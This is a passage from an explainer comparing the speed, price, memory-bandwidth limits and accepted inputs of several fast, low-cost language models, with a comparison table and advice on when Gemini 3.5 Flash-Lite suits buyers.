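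Mercury 3, the newer version, generates more than 1,000 tokens per second, has a context window of 1 million tokens and performs about as well as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, according to a product listing on hunted.space. These are the company's own claims. If independent tests confirm them, Mercury 3 would be more than twice as fast as Flash-Lite and considerably more capable.

A faster model saves more time on longer outputs. At 1,000 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes half a second to write, compared with 1.4 seconds at Flash-Lite's advertised speed. A browser agent that makes 30 such calls in a row would save about 28 seconds.

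### Specialised chips

Some hosts speed up ordinary models with unusual hardware. Most AI chips keep a model's parameters in separate memory next to the processor. Groq's LPU and the chip in Cerebras' CS-3 computer rely on memory built into the processor, which supplies data much faster. In the earlier example of a model that needs 10 gigabytes per token, raising the memory bandwidth from 5,000 to 50,000 gigabytes per second would raise the limit from 500 to 5,000 tokens per second. But built-in memory holds relatively little, so a large model may need many chips.

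Around the end of October, only two models on the leaderboard were faster than Flash-Lite, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL matched its speed. Of the two faster models, Celeris-1 ran at 1,663 tokens per second but had no Intelligence Index score, and K2 Horizon ran at 681 tokens per second and scored 18. Artificial Analysis lists K2 Horizon's cost as $0.00 per task, which may reflect a free service rather than a lasting price.

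The leaderboard does not give the hardware behind either result. K2 Horizon's full name indicates 23 billion active parameters. If each parameter takes one byte and each pass produces one token, 681 tokens per second would require a memory bandwidth of about 15,700 gigabytes per second. Its host must therefore use very fast memory, spread the model over several chips, get more than one token from each pass, or combine these methods. Customers cannot move Flash-Lite to a faster host, because only Google runs it.

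### Which buyers should choose Flash-Lite

In the next table, scores can be compared within a column but not between the two columns. The speed for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes waiting time, and the speed for Muse Ember may too. Prices are for a million input and a million output tokens.

| Model | Price | Tokens per second | Score, July (version 4.1) | Score, autumn (version 5) | Accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
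| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | 439 | 36 | 12 | Text, images, audio, video |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 / $5.00 | 108 | – | 7 | Text, images |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | $0.10 / $0.50 up to 100,000 tokens | 234 | – | 36 | Text, images |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | $0.20 / $1.20 | – | 51 | – | Text, images |
| Muse Ember (max) | $0.07 blended | 502 | – | 36 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | $1.25 / $4.25 | – | 51 | – | Text, images, audio, video |

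Flash-Lite is a strong choice for buyers who need quick, inexpensive answers about audio recordings or video. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* describes a Meta model that accepts the same inputs, but the model's input price is more than four times as high. Muse Ember would be a cheaper alternative if it also takes audio and video, which buyers would need to check.

Another option for recorded speech is to transcribe it first and send the text to a cheaper model. Flash-Lite can summarise an hour of speech directly for about 3.7 cents. Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about 0.15 cents to summarise the transcript, so transcribing first saves money only if transcription costs less than about 3.6 cents an hour. The transcript also loses anything the words don't convey, such as tone of voice.

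Flash-Lite also suits agents that must finish fairly simple tasks quickly, and companies that already rely on Google Cloud and would find it expensive to leave. For sorting, extracting or translating text, a new customer should try Claude Haiku 5.5 and one of OpenAI's Luna models first. For those tasks, Flash-Lite would have to make fewer mistakes or respond noticeably faster to justify its price.
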